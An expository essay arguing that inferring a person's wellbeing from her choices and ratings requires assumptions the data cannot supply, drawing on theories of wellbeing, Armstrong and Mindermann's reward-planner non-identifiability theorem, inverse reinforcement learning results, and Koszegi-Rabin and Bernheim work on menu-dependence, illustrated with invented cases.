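# Why learning human wellbeing from behavior requires assumptions that behavior cannot supply

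## What a learner observes and what it must infer

Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes for that person. Parents, doctors, governments and the makers of some AI systems try to improve it, but none of them can observe it directly. Economists look at what people buy, psychologists ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, and video apps log what their users watch and when they stop. A *learner* here is any researcher or system that infers a person's wellbeing from data about that person.

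A learner can infer wellbeing from purchases, ratings and logs only by assuming which of them count as evidence, and how. Formal results in economics and AI research show that the records cannot supply these assumptions, so better records help only up to a point. This is easy to miss because in ordinary talk "what she wants" can mean several different things.

### Behavior, preference, value and wellbeing

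Behavior is anything a person does that an observer could record, such as Jack ordering soup or Jill going to bed at eleven. Answering a survey is behavior too, but an answer has content that a purchase lacks, so it helps to treat choices and self-reports separately.

Preference is harder to define. *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons* (Hausman, 2012) distinguishes four meanings of the word. Someone who prefers yellow roses to red ones may enjoy them more. A politician who prefers one policy to another judges it better, in some respect or in all. An admissions rule that gives preference to a group favors its members, without anyone liking them more. A waiter who asks whether Jill would prefer the soup or the salad only wants to know which she chooses. Hausman argues that economists mostly mean, and ought to mean, a *total comparative evaluation*, a ranking of the options that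 accounts for every consideration the person judges relevant. That meaning is also the most useful here because it treats a preference as a state of mind, distinct from the act it leads to.

A person's choice may not reflect her preferences when she is mistaken about the facts. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, imagines a vegetarian with a sweet tooth who takes an inferior dessert in a cafeteria because she does not know that the mince pie contains no meat. Anyone who inferred her preferences from this choice would get them wrong. Miscalculation and weakness of will can have the same effect.

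A person also has *values*, which are the considerations that go into her ranking. Fanciullo's *On Sense and Preference* discusses Hausman's example of Jill, who drinks water with dinner because she promised her husband she would stay sober. It is natural to say either that she preferred the wine but drank water anyway, or that, given her promise, she preferred the water. Fanciullo explains the difference by distinguishing what genuinely attracts a person from what merely moves her to act, as when people go to the dentist while loathing the thought of it. Both descriptions fit the same behavior, so an observer who sees Jill drink water learns little about how much she likes wine or how much she cares about promises.

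Some of what people value has little to do with their own lives. The economist Amartya Sen, in passages quoted in *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), distinguished *sympathy* from *commitment*. Sympathy is concern for others that affects your own welfare, as when knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick. You show commitment if that knowledge leaves you feeling no worse off, but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it. Commitment, Sen wrote, "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare". Fanciullo gives a sharper example of someone who prefers to suffer a harm in another person's place. She need not be confused or weak-willed, and she gets what she prefers, yet she may well end up worse off. So a learner could remove every mistake from a person's choices and still not have a measure of how well her life is going.

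*Anti-preferences*, Kreitner's critique of how legal economists use the idea of preference, describes a gap between choices and preferences and another between preferences and welfare. He advises extreme caution wherever either gap cannot be bridged. A learner that tries to infer wellbeing from behavior has to bridge both.

The learner must infer wellbeing, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines as what is ultimately good *for* a person. "Ultimately" excludes things that are good only as means, such as wealth, the example in the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025). "For" distinguishes wellbeing from other kinds of value. A gift to charity may be morally good, and good for those it helps, but it may or may not be good for the donor. We can ask about a person's wellbeing at a particular time or over a whole life, and the two need not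 change together. Economists often call wellbeing "welfare", but Thoma uses that word more broadly, for any general measure of how a policy affects individuals. Someone using it this way might defer to people's preferences out of respect for their autonomy while accepting that people can be mistaken about their own good.

### Three families of theories

A learner that knew all of a person's behavior, preferences and values would still need a theory of wellbeing, an account of what makes a life go well for the person living it. Parfit (1984) sorted such theories into three kinds in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, and philosophers still mostly use that division.

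Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. In Jeremy Bentham's version, the simplest, the value of an experience depends mainly on its length and intensity. Wanting something matters only insofar as getting it feels good. A standard objection is that a barely sentient oyster with a faint, steady pleasure would then have a better life than a fulfilled human if it lived long enough, a conclusion some hedonists accept.

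Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. The view rose along with welfare economics, because pleasure is hard to measure and economists hoped that choices would reveal desires. Kreitner illustrates how it differs from hedonism with a diner who orders chicken, receives steak by mistake, and enjoys it more than she would have enjoyed the chicken. On a strict desire theory, the mistake made her worse off despite the extra pleasure. Desire theorists must also decide which desires count. Parfit imagined an unlimited free supply of a drug that gives no pleasure but causes a powerful craving for it every morning. Becoming an addict would add many satisfied desires to a person's life, but hardly anyone thinks it would improve that life. Many desire theorists therefore give priority to desires about one's life as a whole, or count only the desires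 a person would still have if she were fully informed.

Objective list theories hold that certain things, commonly including knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. Critics find this elitist because it implies that something can benefit a person who neither wants nor enjoys it. Some theorists respond with a hybrid theory, in which the items on the list benefit a person only when that person enjoys or wants them.

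The best-known case that divides the families is Robert Nozick's experience machine. Plugged in for life, you would have whatever experiences you found most enjoyable, such as writing a great novel, and you would never know that they were not real. If wellbeing is pleasure, you should plug in. A desire theorist can point out that you wanted to write a novel, not just to have the experience of writing one, and that on the machine you never do. An objective list theorist will object that life on the machine lacks knowledge and friends. The machine does not separate desire theories from objective list theories, but John Rawls's example of a brilliant mathematician does. Fully informed of her options, she wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. If wellbeing is getting what you want when fully informed, that is the best life for her. Most objective lists would rank it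 low, and a hedonist's verdict would depend on whether she enjoys the counting.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats these cases as fundamental, and warns against dismissing hedonism after only brief thought about the experience machine. The cases matter for a learner because people who agree on all the facts of the story, including what the person feels, wants and does, still disagree about how well her life is going.

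### What it means for data to identify something

Suppose a coffee and a cake together cost $9. Receipts for one coffee and one cake, however many there are, aren't enough to work out the price of the coffee, because $3 and $6 fit them as well as $4 and $5. A different kind of receipt would help. If two coffees and a cake cost $12, the coffee costs $3. An outside assumption would also help, such as that cakes here cost twice as much as coffees. But if that assumption is false, the answer is wrong too, and there is no way to detect the error from the $9 receipts.

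Econometricians call a quantity *identified* when enough data would determine it uniquely. Manski (2003), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Everyday Life*, distinguishes identification problems from statistical error, which comes from having a limited sample and shrinks as the sample grows. An identification problem would remain even with an unlimited sample. He gives the example of a person and a mirror image that move together. The image might cause the person's movements or reflect them, or both might respond to some third thing. Manski observes that someone could watch innumerable such episodes without being able to deduce which explanation is right, and has to bring some understanding of the situation to the observations.

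What people do depends on what they want and on how well they pursue it, and an observer sees only the combined result. Someone who starts another video at one in the morning may want the video more than sleep, or may just as easily want sleep more and be failing to act on it.

### Mara's evenings

Mara and her data are invented, so that the data can stay fixed while the assumptions about them change. On ten nights when she can't lock the video app on her phone, she stays up watching on eight and goes to sleep on two. At noon on ten other days, the app offers her a lock for that night, and she accepts on seven. In the evening she also rates how the evening is going, out of 10, and the next morning she rates the previous day as a whole.

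| What the learner records | Watching | Sleeping |
|---|---|---|
| Choices at night, no lock on offer (10 nights) | 8 | 2 |
| Choices at noon, lock on offer (10 other days) | 3 (declines the lock) | 7 (accepts it) |
| Rating of the evening, given that evening | 7 | 5 |
| Rating of the day, given the next morning | 4 | 6 |

Mara's choices and reports don't consistently show whether the videos or the sleep is better for her. Her choices favor the videos at night and the sleep at noon. She rates watching two points higher than sleeping in the evening, but two points lower by morning.

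Several explanations fit all four rows of the table, so the rows alone don't justify using one half to explain away the other. Mara may see clearly at noon and be weak at night. Or she may only be repeating what people say about screens and sleep at noon, and doing what she actually likes at night. She may take the lock because a colleague depends on her being alert in the morning, in which case her noon choices may express something like Sen's commitment and be little evidence of what is good for her. The morning rating might be a considered judgment of the day, or it might just reflect tiredness.

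Even if the two ratings measure the same thing on the same scale, combining them requires a choice of weights. A plain average gives 5.5 for both watching and sleeping. If the evening rating has weight *w*, between 0 and 1, and the morning rating has weight 1 − *w*, then watching scores 7*w* + 4(1 − *w*), or 4 + 3*w*, and sleeping scores 5*w* + 6(1 − *w*), or 6 − *w*. Watching scores higher exactly when *w* is above one half, but the ratings don't determine *w*. After a thousand nights in the same proportions, the learner could predict Mara very well and still be no closer to knowing what weight to use.

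### From "is" to "ought"

The question was what is *better* for Mara, but the table contains only facts about what she did or answered. David Hume noticed a jump of this kind in the eighteenth century. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, he observed that writers on morals reason for a while about what is the case and then, without comment, begin to say what ought to be, as though the one could be deduced from the other. He found such a deduction "altogether inconceivable".

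Interpreters disagree about exactly what he meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* reports that on the dominant twentieth-century reading, sometimes called Hume's Law, no evaluative conclusion follows validly from purely factual premises. Other interpreters think he made a narrower claim, that people cannot first discover virtue and vice by reasoning alone and need feelings of approval and disapproval. The first reading is the one that matters for Mara. If we add the premise that her choices at noon show what is good for her and her choices at night do not, we can draw a conclusion about what is good for her. But that premise is itself evaluative, and somebody has to supply it.

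*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) presents its theorem about inferring people's values from their behavior as an instance of Hume's point that an "ought" cannot be derived from an "is". The fit is a little loose, since what Mara values is arguably a fact about her mind and not an "ought". But to tell which of her acts express her values and which are lapses, a learner needs a standard of sensible conduct, and her behavior does not contain one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a learner needs such an assumption even to infer which values are probable, because the probability of her behavior given a set of values is undefined until someone specifies how likely she is to take each action if she holds those values.

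## Why behavior does not separate values from rationality

Armstrong and Mindermann use separate symbols for what Mara values and how she pursues it. Her *reward function* R scores each action in each situation according to what she values. Her *planner* p is the rule that turns a reward function into behavior, and it contains all her good sense, biases and lapses. Applying p to R gives her *policy*, which lists what she would do in every situation. The learner has to infer the pair (p, R) from the policy.

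Armstrong and Mindermann make this task as easy as they can by supposing that the learner already knows Mara's whole policy, including what she would do in situations that have never come up. The learner can predict her perfectly, so it would learn nothing more by watching her. They call a planner p and a reward function R *compatible* with her behavior if p(R) equals her policy. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that, paired with that reward function, is compatible with the policy.

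Let p be the planner that outputs Mara's policy whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) is her policy for every reward function R. With this planner, everything Mara does is consistent with her valuing only the smell of diesel. The planner is implausible, but the learner can reject it only by restricting which planners a person might have.

Researchers who infer rewards from behavior already knew of milder ambiguities. One is harmless, since doubling every score changes no choices. Another arises when a learner has seen a rational person in only a few situations. Observing her in more situations can often reduce this ambiguity, though some ambiguity about her wellbeing remains. More observation cannot help here, because the theorem assumes the learner already knows what Mara would do in every situation.

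### Five accounts of Mara

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose Mara's usual behavior has no exceptions. She watches videos on nights when she can't lock the app, and she accepts the lock whenever the app offers it at noon. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three planner-reward pairs that they call degenerate. These pairs fit any policy, including Mara's, but none is a believable account of her.

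The *indifferent* planner follows her policy regardless of the reward function, so we can set every reward to zero. On this account, Mara values nothing and acts purely out of habit. The *greedy* planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate score, and it fits her behavior if each thing she does scores 1 and each alternative scores 0. Watching is then her best option at night, and accepting the lock is her best option at noon, because those are the things she does. The *anti-greedy* planner takes the action with the lowest score, and it fits if each thing she does scores −1 and each alternative scores 0, which means that Mara always chooses the worst option available.

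A friend of Mara's might actually give either of two other accounts. In the first, the discounting account, a good night's sleep is worth 10 to her and watching is worth 6, but she halves the value of anything that lies in the future. She gets the benefit of watching as she watches, and the benefit of sleep the next day. At night she compares 6 for watching with 5 for sleep, so she watches. At noon both benefits lie in the future, so she compares 3 for watching with 5 for sleep and accepts the lock.

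Alternatively, Mara could be perfectly rational, with tastes that differ between noon and night. At noon, the prospect of an early night is worth 5 to her and the prospect of videos is worth 3. At night, watching videos is worth 6 and sleeping is worth 5. She compares the same numbers as before, but they are now her values, not discounted versions of them. Even if she looks ahead at noon, she should take the lock, because an early night is worth 10 in total (5 at noon and 5 at night), while videos are worth 9 (3 and 6).

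| Account | What Mara values | How she chooses | Best for her on an unlocked night | Best for her at noon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Nothing | By habit | No difference | No difference |
| Greedy | Whatever she does | Takes the highest score | Watching | The lock |
| Anti-greedy | Whatever she doesn't do | Takes the lowest score | Sleeping | No lock |
| Discounting | Sleep 10, watching 6 | Halves the future | Sleeping | The lock |
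| Changing tastes | Sleep at noon, videos at night | Takes the highest total | Watching | The lock |

All five accounts predict the same behavior forever, but a system designed to help Mara would treat her differently depending on which account it used. Under the discounting account, she loses 4 points every time she stays up, so the system should try to get her to bed, whereas under the changing-tastes account it should leave her alone.

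Even if the learner knew how Mara discounts, its difficulty would remain, as Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. (*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the field of machine learning that infers reward functions from behavior.) In their example, joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefits a step after that have a reward of 30. A person divides any reward *t* steps away by 1 + *t*, a form of *hyperbolic discounting*, which psychologists have found to describe people fairly well. Before joining, she values the whole plan at −1 − 8 + 10, or 1, which is better than going home for 0. Once she has joined, she values exercising at −16 + 15, or −1, so going home looks better.

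Her discounting alone does not determine what she does next. A *resolute* person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A *naive* one joins, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A *sophisticated* one foresees this and never joins. If Mara were naive, she would expect to go to bed on time anyway and would have no reason to want the lock, so explaining her behavior by discounting also requires assuming that she knows her own weakness.

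Skalse and Abate then suppose that the learner knows both the discounting and the type of planner, up to some random noise in the choices. They prove that in nearly any environment that ends after a limited number of steps, for every reward function there is another that produces exactly the same behavior but has a different best course of action. "Best" here means best for someone who discounts exponentially, multiplying by the same factor for each step of delay, which is the only kind of discounting that never leads to reversals like the one at the gym. The exception is when that factor matches the person's own discounting over the first step.

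Mara's unlocked nights illustrate why this happens. If watching is worth 6 and sleep 10, watching comes out one point ahead when she halves the value of sleep. The same is true if watching is worth 1.5 and sleep 1. Without discounting, sleep is better in the first case and watching is better in the second. A learner could use her choices at noon to tell the two cases apart, but only if it were justified in assuming that she values the same things at noon as at night, which is false under the changing-tastes account.

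### How much a learner can lose

Being wrong about Mara's reward function matters only if it leads the learner to do something bad for her. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the damage by *regret*, which is how much less reward the learner's policy gets than the best policy would, under her true reward function. Whatever policy the learner adopts, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy under any reward function.

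The half comes from comparing any reward function R with its negative, −R. A policy loses under −R whatever it gains under R, so its regrets under the two add up to the distance between the best and worst possible scores. At least one of the regrets must therefore be half that distance or more. Mara's behavior is compatible with both R and −R, so the learner can't exclude either.

Suppose the learner must decide each night whether to lock the app. Locking it scores 1 if sleep is better for Mara and −1 if watching is better, and leaving it open scores the reverse. Compared with the better choice, always locking the app loses either 0 or 2 points a night, while locking it on alternate nights loses an average of 1 in either case. Alternating requires no knowledge of Mara, but without an assumption about her, the learner can't use what it knows to guarantee a smaller average loss.

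The bound comes from 2017 work by Tom Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals, and a referee for Armstrong and Mindermann saw little novelty in carrying it over. It is a worst-case bound, so it has to hold for the anti-greedy Mara as well as the discounting one. Anyone with grounds for dismissing the anti-greedy Mara can do better, and the obvious candidate is that she is a needlessly complicated explanation.

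### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to argue that Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, doesn't work for separating values from planners. Scientists regularly use it to solve a similar problem. Infinitely many curves pass through ten points on a graph, but if the points lie along a straight line, we draw the line, and the eleventh point usually falls on it too.

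They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question. Start with the simplest pair compatible with Mara's policy, whatever it happens to be. A program that contains this pair can produce her policy by applying the planner to the reward function, which takes very little extra code. Once it has the policy, a little more code turns it into any of the degenerate pairs:

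- For the indifferent pair, follow the policy and set all rewards to zero.
- For the greedy pair, score 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, then take the highest score.
- For the anti-greedy pair, do the same with the signs reversed and take the lowest score.

So each degenerate pair is at most slightly longer than the simplest compatible pair, even if the simplest pair is the true one.

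Even if we ban the degenerate pairs, every sensible pair still has a *negation*, in which the reward function has the opposite sign and the planner reverses it again before acting. The negation of the discounting account gives sleep a value of −10 and watching −6, halves the value of whatever lies in the future, and has Mara choose the lower number. At night she compares −6 with −5 and watches. At noon she compares −3 with −5 and takes the lock. Her behavior is the same as in the original account, and the two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of the program. But an assistant that believed the negation would keep her up every night, because it would think she valued watching more than sleep.

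Simplicity helps with the curves because they predict different eleventh points, so later data will usually show if we chose the wrong one. Compatible pairs all predict the same behavior from Mara, so any of them would do if the aim were only to predict her. But the aim is to learn which part of the program represents what she values, and the program's length is a poor guide to that. Engineers often write programs that minimize a cost where an economist would maximize a benefit. A program that picks the lowest number could describe someone sensibly avoiding costs or someone perversely choosing the least of what she values, and its length is the same either way.

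### What is proved and what is conjectured

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum complexity, and that a pair and its negation are about equally complex. Both proofs assume a programming language in which the steps above are short. To conclude that Occam's razor would favor a degenerate pair over the reasonable one, they also need the reasonable pair to be well above the minimum complexity, which they only conjecture. By "reasonable" they mean compatible with human judgments about rationality, and formally defining that would solve most of the original problem.

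One of several arguments for the conjecture is that a reasonable pair contains a lot of detail about when, and by how much, a person falls short of her own values. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner has to get all such differences right. But this shows only that the reasonable pair is complex, and human behavior is complex too. If Mara's behavior does arise from values filtered through biases, the shortest program for her behavior might work the same way. The reasonable pair could then be the simplest, with the degenerate pairs a few lines longer.

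Another argument is that people differ in how they divide the same behavior into values and rationality. American and Indian subjects gave systematically different explanations of the same acts. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a puzzle in decision theory, the respondents disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. I find this more persuasive in one respect, because even if one division turned out to be the simplest, that would be no reason to expect people to endorse it.

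The remaining argument, that philosophers and economists have looked for a simple rule for centuries without finding one, is suggestive at best. A referee of an earlier draft of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper thought the central claim was probably true but needed more rigorous support, and accepted their explanation after reading their reply. The referee also wanted an upper limit on how much longer "slightly longer" could be. The limit matters because the usual way of turning program lengths into probabilities halves the probability for each extra bit. Ten extra bits would make a degenerate pair about a thousand times less likely than the pair it is compared with.

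The choice of programming language matters for the same reason. Someone could design a language in which "0" stands for the reasonable pair and every other pair takes pages to write. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and add that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. But whoever designed that language would already need to know the reasonable pair, so the normative assumption would still be there, hidden in the language.

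Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help either. The greedy pair looks slow because it has to run the policy once for every action it compares, so we might penalize running time as well as length. But the indifferent pair runs about as fast as the policy itself, and Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a shortcut that speeds up the other two if the planner can read the reward function's code. We might instead require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That excludes all three degenerate pairs but allows mixtures of them, such as one in which Mara is indifferent at night and greedy at noon.

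### Assuming that people are roughly rational

One could reply that nobody starts from total ignorance about planners, and that we can assume people mostly do what is good for them by their own lights, with some mistakes. Most work in inverse reinforcement learning makes this assumption. The standard version is *noisy rationality*, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which a person chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ). Q is the value of the action, including what it leads to later, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she makes fewer mistakes.

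This can work very well. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences, describes a system that learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. Drivers know their roads and soon find out if a route is slow, so it is plausible that their mistakes are mostly random.

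Mara's mistakes, if she makes any, are not random. She watched on eight of ten unlocked nights, so with β = 1 the learner infers that watching is better by the natural logarithm of 8/2, or about 1.4 points. At noon she took the lock seven times out of ten, so it infers that the lock is better by about 0.8. By giving her different values at noon and at night, the learner in effect adopts the changing-tastes account. If it instead assumes that her values stay the same, it can pool all twenty choices, of which eleven favored watching, and infer that watching is better by 0.2. Neither calculation allows for the discounting account, in which sleep is better than watching by 10 to 6.

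Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman warned in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) that if a bias repeatedly keeps someone from choosing what she prefers, a learner may conclude that she doesn't prefer it. Their model allows for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, and infers these together with the person's preferences. This is an improvement if she has those biases, but the list of possible biases is itself an assumption about her planner.

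The learner also cannot test the assumption of noisy rationality by checking how well it fits. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) includes a proof that any policy that gives every action some chance is noisily rational under some reward function. One such reward function is the logarithm of each action's probability. For Mara's nights, that means −0.2 for watching and −1.6 for sleeping, which reproduces her behavior perfectly. This reward function closely resembles the greedy account, on which she values whatever she does, and it would fit just as well if every late night were a lapse.

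### Assuming that people learn from experience

A less strict assumption is that people make mistakes at first but learn. Someone new to a film service may try several genres before discovering that she likes thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer from watching such a person. The answer depends heavily on what "learning" means.

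In one version, the person has *vanishing regret*, meaning that her average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks toward zero. The observer can then do well by guessing that whatever she did last is best for her. If her total regret after T choices is at most f(T), the observer's total loss from acting on these guesses is at most 1 + f(T), so the observer's average loss also shrinks toward zero. But the observer can't in general learn anything about her preferences beyond which action is best. The proof uses the example of a person who always takes the same action. She has no regret whether that action is worth 1 and all the others 0, or all the actions are worth the same, so her behavior can't show how much she would mind losing that action.

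In the other version, the person is noisily rational about her current estimate of each action's value, and her estimates converge on the truth. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer can then recover the whole reward function, up to a constant set by convention, from how often she takes each action. The average error again shrinks toward zero, provided the observer knows β. Her less frequent choices are now informative because the assumption specifies how often she makes mistakes of each size.

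Suppose Mara keeps watching on exactly eight of every ten unlocked nights for the rest of her life. An observer who assumes noisy rationality with β = 1 will conclude that watching is better than sleeping by about 1.4 points. An observer who assumes vanishing regret must conclude that the two are equally good, since otherwise she would lose something on a fixed share of nights and her average regret would never vanish. Both observers have the same unlimited data, so their conclusions differ only because they assume different planners.

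Both versions also assume that mistakes fade with experience. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their noisily rational learner doesn't capture the limits of human rationality, because the learner must eventually estimate every value perfectly. If the discounting account is true, Mara can know exactly what sleep is worth and still halve its value when she chooses each night. If she then came to watch on every unlocked night, an observer who assumed vanishing regret would conclude that watching was at least as good for her as sleep, even though she was losing 4 points a night.

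## Why even fully rational choices do not reveal wellbeing

Suppose now that Mara never makes a mistake. She knows what each option would be like, never gives in to weakness, and always chooses what is best for her. The learner now has this correct assumption about her planner, which it lacked before, along with full information about what she would choose from any set of options.

The learner may still be unable to tell whether she is better off with the lock or without it. *Choices, situations, and happiness* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2008) proves that this difficulty arises for any rational person, even with unlimited data. Most policies, and many product changes, change people's options. To judge such a change, a learner has to compare a person's wellbeing across situations, but her choices only compare the options within a situation.

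### The candy and the apple

Call the options a person faces her *menu*, X, and the option she picks c(X). Let h(x | X) be how well off she is if she picks x from X. This depends on the menu because the options she turns down can affect how she feels about the one she takes. Her wellbeing when she faces the menu is then H(X) = h(c(X) | X). A person who is rational in Kőszegi and Rabin's sense picks the x for which h(x | X) is highest.

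Suppose someone always picks candy over an apple. The two accounts of her below use invented numbers.

| Account | Candy, when she can have either | Apple, when she can have either | Apple, when there is no candy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not tempted | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Tempted | 4 | 3 | 5 |

On both accounts she takes the candy, because 4 is more than 3. If the candy doesn't tempt her, removing it makes her one point worse off. If it does, she would enjoy an apple more with no candy around, so removing the candy makes her one point better off. When there is no candy, she has nothing to choose between, so her choices give no evidence about the last column.

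Kőszegi and Rabin's theorem applies to any collection of menus and any record of what a person picks from each. For each menu in the collection, there is some wellbeing function h under which all her choices are rational and she is better off with that menu than with any other.

*Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky, 2024) shows why with a short argument. If a utility function U(X, x) accounts for a person's choices of x from each menu X, then so does U(X, x) + W(X), where W is any function of the menu alone. Adding W(X) changes the utility of every option on a menu by the same amount, so the best option is still the best and she chooses as before. But because W can be anything, the comparison between menus can change by any amount. In the table, the tempted person's scores are the other person's plus a W that is 2 when there is no candy and 0 when she can have either.

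We can prove the theorem by giving a score of 1 to whatever she picks from each menu and 0 to everything else, then adding 1 to every score in the menu that is supposed to be best for her. She gets 2 from that menu and 1 from every other menu, and all her choices are still rational.

Kőszegi and Rabin call the theorem trivial once stated, and their first example is deliberately absurd. If someone always chooses cake over a painful early death, her choices alone cannot rule out that she would be best off if death were her only option. They point out that common sense is enough to dismiss this possibility. Common sense is less decisive in other cases.

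### Norma's equal split

Bernheim and colleagues give the example of Norma, who has to divide some money between herself and a friend and always divides it equally. She would feel responsible if she left her friend with nothing, but she is selfish at heart and wishes someone else would make the decision and give her everything.

Suppose the prize is $10. Norma gains a point for every dollar she gets and loses a point for every dollar of inequality that she could have avoided. An equal split gives her 5 points. Keeping everything gives her 10 − 10, or 0, and any other division also gives her less than 5. But if someone else hands her the $10, she could not have avoided the inequality, so she gets 10 points.

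Ruth, unlike Norma, minds the inequality itself, whoever causes it. She also gets 5 from an equal split and 0 from keeping everything, but she still gets 0 if someone hands her the whole $10. Norma's score always equals Ruth's plus the smallest inequality available on the menu. This added amount depends only on the menu, like W(X), so the two women make the same choice from every menu. A learner that observed either woman's choices could not tell whether giving her the whole prize would please or upset her.

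Kőszegi and Rabin show that what guides a person's choices can have nothing to do with what makes her better off. Let f and g be any two ways of scoring an allocation of money. Suppose a person's wellbeing is f minus θ times the gap between the highest g available and the g of her choice. If θ is large enough, she always picks the allocation with the highest g. The penalty is then zero, so her wellbeing equals f even though g alone determines her choices. For Norma, g is equality and f is the money she keeps.

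When people choose something for themselves, they also get any pride, guilt or anxiety that comes from choosing it. When a government or an app chooses for them, they get the thing without those feelings, and perhaps with others, such as resentment. The same $10 can therefore be worth different amounts to the same person depending on who decides that they get it. Bernheim and colleagues call this the *Non-Comparability Problem*.

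### Why choosing the menu does not help

A learner might try to get around this problem by letting people choose their menus. At noon, Mara can choose whether videos will be available that evening. If she chooses to lock them, that seems to imply she is better off with the shorter menu.

If Norma is offered the chance to pass her decision to someone who will certainly give her everything, she can still bring about an equal split by refusing. The inequality is therefore still avoidable, and accepting would give her 0, so she refuses and splits the money. Ruth also refuses, so the offer does not help to tell them apart.

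In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Kőszegi and Rabin describe someone who would be happier without access to candy but never gets rid of it, because that would mean admitting she is too weak to resist. She keeps the candy however the learner presents the choice, so she behaves just like someone who isn't tempted by candy at all.

Someone could also, though this is less likely, restrict herself whenever she can and yet be better off without the option. Suppose Mara's evenings are worth 6 to her when the app has no lock. Once the app offers one, an evening is worth 5 if she accepts the lock and 4 if she declines it and stays up, because she then feels foolish. She accepts every time, so the lock looks popular to the learner, even though adding it lowered the value of each evening by 1.

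Some economists rule out such cases by assumption. In an influential model of temptation, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (2001) suppose that how a person feels about a menu doesn't depend on which other menus she could have had. Kőszegi and Rabin accept that this can make sense when time separates the two choices, as it does for Mara, who chooses at noon and again at night, because giving something up in advance may feel different from resisting it on the spot. But the assumption excludes people like Norma, who care only about which outcomes were open to them and which one they brought about, regardless of the number of steps. Kőszegi and Rabin prove that for such people, no sequence of choices can reveal more than the simple choices do.

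Bernheim and colleagues prove a related result for a person who chooses in several stages, such as a cuisine, then a restaurant, then a dish. Her utility is the value u(x) of what she ends up with, plus a feeling attached to each stage. The feeling is zero if that stage leaves her no choice, so if someone simply assigns her x, her utility is u(x). They prove that a learner with data on her choices at every stage up to some limit can replace u with any other function and adjust the feelings so that all her choices stay the same.

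Turning Norma into Ruth takes one such adjustment. Norma values the whole prize at 10, but has a feeling of −10 if she takes it when she could have shared. Replacing both numbers with 0 gives Ruth. If Norma can pass the decision to someone else at an earlier stage, she also has a feeling of −10 about doing that, and the same replacement works. However many stages there are, any remaining difference depends only on the first-stage menu, which nobody chose.

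A researcher can avoid the result by assuming that the choice at the first stage brings no feelings of its own. Norma's refusal to pass on the decision would then show that she would be worse off if someone gave her everything, which is true of Ruth but not of Norma. Bernheim and colleagues describe such assumptions as "both untestable and indispensable" when the only data are choices. Without such an assumption, u could be any function. Testing the assumption would require observing choices at a still earlier stage, and the researcher could interpret those only by assuming that they, too, bring no feelings.

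Many studies still assume that choices reveal wellbeing. For example, if someone is indifferent between accepting $2 and performing a decision task that pays $3, a researcher might infer that making the decision costs her $1. The economists Stefano DellaVigna, John List and Ulrike Malmendier used a similar method to measure how much people dislike requests for charity. They observed whether people avoided answering the door when they knew a fundraiser was coming.

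Bernheim and colleagues examined this case with a survey of 496 people. They asked respondents to imagine being home and choosing not to answer the door to someone collecting for a children's hospital, and also to imagine being out and seeing the visit on a doorbell camera. Respondents who seemed inclined to donate expected to feel guiltier and less happy if they had chosen not to answer than if they had been out. These are only predictions about imagined situations, but they suggest that people's avoidance of a request is a poor guide to how they would feel if a ban prevented the request.

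Feelings about choosing might fade as the choice gets further from the outcome. Someone may feel less about picking a restaurant than about picking a dish, and nothing about agreeing to discuss restaurants next week. Bernheim and colleagues suggest that suitably remote choices of menus could then solve the problem. But they add that if people felt nothing because they had lost track of where a long series of choices led, their choices would not reveal what was good for them.

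### When it is safe to ignore the menu

Kőszegi and Rabin want economists to keep inferring wellbeing from choices. Economists usually assume *menu-independence*, which means that an option is equally good for a person whatever else she could have chosen, or h(x | X) = h(x | Y) for any two menus that contain x. Under this assumption, the option a rational person picks from {x, y} is also the one that would be better for her if someone assigned it to her. Kőszegi and Rabin think the assumption is often a good enough approximation, and that there is little reason to worry about it without a specific reason for doubt. For example, someone who buys one brand of rice is unlikely to be bothered that she could have bought another.

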